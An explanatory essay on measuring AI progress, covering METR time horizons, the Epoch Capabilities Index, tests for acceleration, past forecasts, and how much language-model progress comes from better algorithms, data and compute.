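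Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had a better guarantee on worst-case running time than the simplex method, but it was much slower on real problems. Conversely, linear programming solvers became nine times faster between 2001 and 2020, even though Koch and colleagues report little theoretical progress.

Some other recent discoveries have even less practical use. Ben Recht, who writes about optimisation, discusses "galactic algorithms", which are faster only on problems too large for any computer. In October, OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of meeting a set of logical conditions all at once. Recht (2026) reports in *Galactus the Devourer* that it uses exhaustive search unless the problem has at least 10^(10^25) variables. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a new method for multiplying n-digit numbers that lowers the exponent of a logarithm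 by about 1.6 × 10^−55. Even if n were the number of atoms in the universe, this would save less than one part in 10^50.

Sherry and Thompson's method ignores constant factors in the number of steps, so it would count some galactic algorithms as real progress. They checked for this by counting the steps in 65% of their algorithm families and found almost the same gains, although fast matrix multiplication was a known exception. That check came five years before the AI discoveries of 2026, so it can't show whether those discoveries follow the same pattern.

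Impractical theory sometimes becomes useful later, as Gomory's cutting planes did. OpenAI's linear-programming algorithm may eventually contribute to faster solvers, but the proof alone is not evidence of a speed-up.

### Why hardware and methods are hard to separate

For a list of fixed length, the gains from a faster computer and a better sorting method multiply. But people use faster computers to take on larger problems, which makes better algorithms more valuable. The table shows how many names each combination could sort in one second.

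| Computer | Bubble sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 1 million steps a second | 1,000 | 63,000 |
| New: 1 billion steps a second | 32,000 | 40 million |

The new computer alone raises the number 32-fold, and merge sort alone raises it 63-fold. Together they raise it 40,000-fold, compared with the roughly 2,000-fold we would get by multiplying the separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, hardware gets 33% of the credit if we count the computer first and 61% if we count merge sort first. Neither answer is more correct, and estimates of algorithmic gains in AI training have the same problem.

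Better methods can also make it worthwhile to buy more hardware. Monte Carlo tree search made good use of extra computing power, and in 2008 the developers of the Go program MoGo began running it on supercomputers. That same year, researchers published a linear programming problem with 29 million variables that no solver could handle. In 2009, one solver took 139 days to solve it. Koch and colleagues later solved it in 16.5 hours, using newer software and a machine with 88 cores and far more memory.

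Hardware and methods don't always reinforce each other. Mixed-integer solvers split a problem into many cases and search through them. Extra processor cores help by searching several cases at once, but better algorithms leave fewer cases to search, so Koch and colleagues think the two now work together less well than they used to. More computing power alone would not have helped the old solvers much either. Only 14 problems in the study took them between two hours and a day, so allowing twelve times as long made few more problems solvable.

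New hardware may also be useless until someone adapts the methods to it. In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs suited the problem poorly because they work best on dense grids of numbers, and the grids in linear programs are mostly zeros. Researchers have since developed algorithms that suit GPUs better, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that GPUs are increasingly effective at solving linear programs.

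## Are AI capabilities growing exponentially, and have they sped up?

The length of software task that the best AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. METR first put the doubling time at seven months, and its latest figure is just under four months. Other tests of programming and mathematics also show a speed-up from 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. There is much less evidence of such rapid progress on work that requires judgment. On real research tasks inside OpenAI, AI agents succeed far less often than METR's results suggest.

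### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models. Its task set of January 2026 contains 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a small AI model, and a program automatically scores each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, so it used an expert's figure.
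2. Each AI model attempts each task without help, typically eight times according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). How long the model takes doesn't matter.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

4. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = a/b.

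The constant b shows how quickly a model's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 0.5 completes 88% of 15-minute tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks, so it still fails many tasks much shorter than its horizon. The longest tasks it completes 80% of the time take people about 35 minutes.

METR also publishes these 80% horizons, but they are not a separate check on the trend. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts to succeed at some very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it has got no worse at short tasks.

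### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a short time, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solved this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses this method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty d and a slope s for each test. The expected score is:

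1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

The table applies this formula to three imaginary models and two benchmarks, with s set to 1.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (d = 0) | Hard benchmark (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 73% |

The easy benchmark barely separates B from C, and the hard one provides little information about A. But B gets a useful score on both, so we can use it to compare A with C. With enough models like B, we can compare models released years apart.

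The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

### Why one graph is straight and the other exponential

Gregory Lewis argued that the ECI's straight line and the time horizon's exponential show the same progress, and the two formulas above explain how. Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it one point harder for AI, and models gain three points of ability a year.

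| Year | Ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 3 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 64 minutes |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 hours |

Ability grows linearly, while the time horizon grows exponentially. These trends are consistent only if task difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans need.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

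The best models crossed the flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour, so the horizon probably exaggerates their progress over those years. The flat stretch can't have exaggerated the next year's progress, because the rise from one hour to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 took place entirely above it.

### From seven months to less than four

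The seven-month doubling time came from METR's original March 2025 paper. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

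Both columns show faster growth in recent years. But the revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though most of the models were the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. So the size of the speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR includes. The "since 2019" row is also a weak test of how much the new tasks matter, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

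By then the tasks were becoming too easy. METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of the 31. When a model passes nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks in the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. A summary of *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

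METR added the last point to this series, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in May 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

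Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already reported this pace of tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. On these figures, the horizon's exponential growth sped up around 2024 and has continued at the faster rate, with no sign of a further speed-up during 2026.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A shorter doubling time in recent data could result from noise or from the choice of where to start the trend line. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

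Epoch fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the measure, t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | No acceleration |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models follow their own trend |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | The pace may change once, at a date the data choose |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
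| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by a constant amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Each increase is a constant factor larger than the last |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon is growing exponentially. An exponential curve would mean that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

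Epoch scored the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a cutoff date and measuring its errors on later models. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the conclusions held each time.

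The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The ECI doesn't use human task times, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain its acceleration.

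Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, whereas developers have recently been training models under different conditions. The speed-up may therefore be specific to the conditions that models train for, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

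The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line, because there were no reasoning models to put on it. The test is good evidence that the pace changed, but it can't be used to predict when the pace will change again.

### Why the test found no single winner

For any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. Epoch tested how close the results were by removing data points, singly or in blocks, and checking whether another curve then did best. Several curves beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, which was Epoch's threshold for treating a curve as a serious contender.

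The next table shows why such curves are hard to separate. All four pass through the same values in years 0, 2 and 4.

| Year | Broken line | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 80 | 96 | 112 | 144 |

The curves stay within about three points of each other for four years, and random differences between models could easily hide a gap that small. Two years later, the highest curve is almost twice the lowest, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 8.

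Some people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially because they think a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months. A reader of Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* replies that people don't work this way. A junior programmer who can build a major feature alone is still far from being able to lead a million-line project. I find neither argument decisive, since the first assumes that longer tasks need no new skills and the second assumes that AI learns those skills as people do.

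### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Todd, a writer on AI, examined whether a second acceleration began in early 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's version put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, where Mythos was strongest.

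He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. METR's later figure of 3.6 months supports his caution, because a lasting speed-up should have shortened the doubling time by November.

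Todd also looked at revenue, which has real units and is hard to inflate by training for a test. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. This looks faster than exponential, but it can happen even if each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd found a similar pattern in the real figures, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

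### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although it often comes from a few people's attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included and found them quite uncertain. If the human times are all off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

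The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the times by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If experts' guesses are twice the true times for the longest tasks but correct for the short ones, the trend includes one doubling that didn't happen. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error in the other direction, though it can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, their times are shorter than a typical engineer's, and the true horizon has grown faster than the graph shows.

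The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One reply to the post was that this affects individual models' scores more than the six-year trend, which also appears in other datasets.

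### Tasks with checkable answers

A more important limitation is that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic.

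METR's November update included some work that is harder to check. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

There has been some progress on these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But these grades only rank models, so they can't show whether judgment is improving faster than before. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

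### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the METR trend is badly misleading about real work. He estimates models' 80% time horizons from their ECI scores and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about research tasks inside the companies. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models.

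Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare each company's agents with the best model from any company, so part of the gap is the leading developer's advantage. He puts the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Dividing that by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates can be used to check the first figure. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on how the company's staff use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

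| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these rates, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives rough horizons for OpenAI's own work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

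The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, although estimating it requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. Naam is also right that this horizon has grown slowly, but the 50% horizon grew fast enough to double every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. Whether AI is improving exponentially at OpenAI's real work therefore depends heavily on which success rate we choose.

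One possible reason for the difference is that some tasks fail however capable the agent is, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then stay short well after it had become good at the work. Naam acknowledges that critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably give harder work to agents they have come to trust.

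Naam's point about the level of ability is stronger than his point about the trend. A working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, so the gap is wide even at 50% success, though OpenAI's staff may not have been using the same models that METR tested. Length is also not the only thing that makes real work difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A time horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that an agent can be left alone with a week of ordinary work.

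### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters who extended the original seven-month trend expected too little. Extending it from 50 minutes in March 2025 gives a horizon of about six hours by November 2026, but METR reported a working week. In January 2026, Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year from just under 20 hours to 24 because she knew recent growth might be faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

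Forecasts that growth would keep speeding up were less accurate in 2025. In April, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario that included a faster-than-exponential curve. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and noted that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025.

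| Forecast | Predicted horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 6 hours by November 2026 | About a working week |
| Greenblatt's fast case | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027* curve, 80% success | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in early 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, probably 15 to 40 | About a working week by November |

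The comparisons are approximate because METR changed its tasks. For example, it later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours, which makes the eight-hour case look less far off.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have since erred in the opposite direction. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a speed-up of about that size. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the time horizon's growth had not slowed by November 2026.

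## How much of language-model progress comes from better training methods?

Better methods probably account for between a third and somewhat more than half of the recent progress in language models, and more training compute accounts for the rest. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about twofold to sixfold. The range is wide partly because the most important inventions work better at larger scale, so their benefit grew as developers bought more chips.

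### Measuring methods in units of compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. Researchers can measure it directly by training models with the old and new methods until they reach the same score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

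Retraining old designs at the scale of today's leading language models would be far too expensive. For those models, researchers estimate the gain as the progress left over once they have accounted for compute:

1. They estimate how performance improves with compute when the method stays the same, usually from a scaling law.
2. They use that curve to calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to match a newer model.
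3. They divide the answer by the compute that the newer model used.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^24 FLOP and the next year's model with 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If matching the second model with the old method would have taken 2.46 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer's effective compute has grown 24.6-fold. Actual compute accounts for a factor of 4.1, and better methods account for the remaining factor of 6. As before, each factor's share of the credit is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth.

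| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 6 | 56% |
| More training compute | 4.1 | 44% |
| Total | 24.6 | 100% |

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so in this example they contribute about 11% of the total. Larger budgets and longer training runs contribute another 33%.

The leftover factor includes everything that improves a model without adding compute, such as new designs, cleaner data, and training on questions that resemble the tests. It also includes any error in the compute figures. If researchers overestimate how fast compute has grown, they will underestimate how fast methods have improved.

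### From 22,000-fold to sixfold a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives the best-known early estimate. Ho and his co-authors fitted a scaling law with a time trend to the results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, or by 1.8 to 5.3 across the confidence interval.

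*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total from that study at about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about 10-million-fold over roughly the same period, so methods contributed about 38% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

The 22,000-fold figure may be too high. Developers with large budgets may also have had better methods, and a statistical fit can then mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In a 2025 analysis cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that correcting for such correlations might reduce the gain by about a factor of ten. Methods would still have improved about 2,200-fold, or twofold a year.

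The newer estimate comes from the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues measured capability by combined benchmark scores instead of pretraining loss and found that efficiency had improved about sixfold a year. Their scores cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) on their original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

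Even this fairly narrow interval is consistent with very different efficiency gains. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 24.6-fold a year. If that growth produced the 0.55 units, and capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, then 0.45 units would correspond to 14-fold growth and 0.67 to 49-fold. Dividing by 4.1 gives an efficiency gain of 3.4 to 12 times a year. This range does not include uncertainty about the compute figures or about how much capability extra compute produces.

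The estimate also relies on one number to describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that this works well for most benchmarks, though Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. Developers who concentrate on skills that benchmarks cover will appear to have made their training more efficient in general. Later models also went through more reinforcement learning, whose effects a study of pretraining loss would not measure. An estimate based on benchmarks should therefore be higher than one based on pretraining loss, even if both are accurate.

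### Taking a modern model apart

Neither of these estimates shows which inventions produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues looked for these inventions with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older or simpler versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

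The components included the optimiser, which sets how the model's values change after each batch of text, and the positional encoding, which marks where each fragment of text comes in the sequence. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The choice of schedule for the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement from all the changes together, including the newer basic design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Two changes may partly solve the same problem, so adopting one reduces the gain from the other. Multiplying gains from separate papers is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

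Some improvements were hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each fragment of text. Better data might add a factor of up to 3, and better ways of dividing text into fragments about 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these factors give a gain of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained if the true gain was 22,000-fold.

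### Inventions that work better at scale

The missing factor could come from methods whose benefit grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared two model designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the usual choice for language before 2017, processes text one fragment at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier text. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can access each earlier fragment directly. Almost all large language models now use it.

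The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated gap was 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain estimated in the 2024 study for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

Two scaling laws with the same floor, E, but different constants show why the gap widens:

Old design: loss − E = A·C^(−a)

New design: loss − E = B·C^(−b)

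To match a new-design model that used compute C, the old design needs an amount C_old for which A·C_old^(−a) equals B·C^(−b). Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives:

compute-equivalent gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 30% larger than a, the gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The next table shows the second case, starting from a hypothetical tenfold gain at 10^18 FLOP.

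| Training compute of the new model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 10 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 40 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 160 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 630 |

The new design is the same in every row. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain from this design grows by about 53% a year without any further inventions.

By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the smaller improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 all at once, the model became less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tested.

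The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model multiplied by the number of text fragments it reads, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his co-authors recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

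With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 29 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule increases both tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small models, which Kaplan's team used in its experiments, but the older rule wastes more compute as scale increases. At 2023 compute levels, switching to the Chinchilla rule had about the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute.

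Gundlach and colleagues then extended their measured trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, to reconstruct the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. They would account for about 72% of the older 22,000-fold estimate, which is 6.5 times as large as the reconstructed total. The difference between the two totals could come from better data, many small inventions that the study left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

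This history looks less like the smooth exponential implied by an eight-month halving time. The reconstructed gain averages about 2.1 times a year over eleven years, but most of it came from two changes whose value rose as developers spent more on compute.

Developers with small compute budgets gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that ten years of Moore's law would give.

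### Why the credit depends on the baseline

As with the two sorting methods, how much credit each change gets depends on the order in which we count them. In the example where the gain rises from 10 to 160, suppose a developer moves from the old design at 10^18 FLOP to the new design at 10^22. Effective compute, meaning the compute the old design would have needed for the same result, rises 1.6-million-fold.

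| Order of changes | Credit to the new design | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| New design first, then more compute | 16% | 84% |
| More compute first, then new design | 35% | 65% |

The new design gets twice as much credit when we count it after the increase in budget, because its gain is 160-fold with the larger budget and only tenfold with the old one.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older method we compare against. If developers kept using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer but trained it with more compute each year, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold, so that comparison would show no improvement in methods.

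This is a serious problem for extrapolating trends in algorithmic efficiency. Progress measured against an LSTM could remain exponential for years after researchers stopped finding better methods, provided compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow sharply. Researchers might also find fewer new methods, because a method valuable at large scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test.

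How much this affects AI companies' own figures depends on what they compare. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare each model with its recent predecessors. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times.

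Comparing the methods at constant compute means estimating what the 2026 methods could have achieved with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The growth in compute has inflated the company's figure, but far less than if the company had compared its methods with a ten-year-old design. Davidson therefore expects the bias to be small. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this, which they haven't done.

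### How far small experiments can be trusted

The 352-fold gain from the Transformer is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, using models with at most about 29 million adjustable values, and then extended the curves to about 10^22 FLOP.

Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain over such a wide range. In the formula above, raising b/a from 1.30 to 1.35 would multiply the gain over five orders of magnitude by about 1.8. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by up to 25%, the exact gains changed, but the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the reconstructed progress.

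A fair comparison also requires good settings for both designs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while few have tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap between optimisers. A 2025 study found that, with the right settings, there was only a very small difference between training Transformers with a simple optimiser called SGD and with the newer Adam, although researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse for Transformers.

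I think these objections weaken the individual numbers more than the main finding. The gap between the two designs widened within the range the experiments covered, and an earlier study of speech also found that Transformers improve more steeply with scale. But the evidence is too imprecise to show whether the gain in 2023 was 352-fold or, say, 150-fold. The study also excludes inventions made after 2023, which may depend on scale differently.

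### Better data

The largest gap in those experiments is training data. A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so it is hard to use loss to compare models trained on different collections. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares such models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI.

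| Source of improvement, 2019–2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 66% |
| Better models and training recipes | 3.7 | 34% |
| Both, if they multiply | 44 | 100% |

Newer recipes and newer data together gave a gain of about 1.9 times a year. Their effects were mostly independent, since adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores. The newer recipes did not need the newer data to work.

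The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion text fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on far more of the web, and their creators used trained programs to select the pages most likely to improve a model. If this selection favours text that resembles multiple-choice tests, it may help particularly on those tests, so the 12-fold gain might not apply equally to other abilities.

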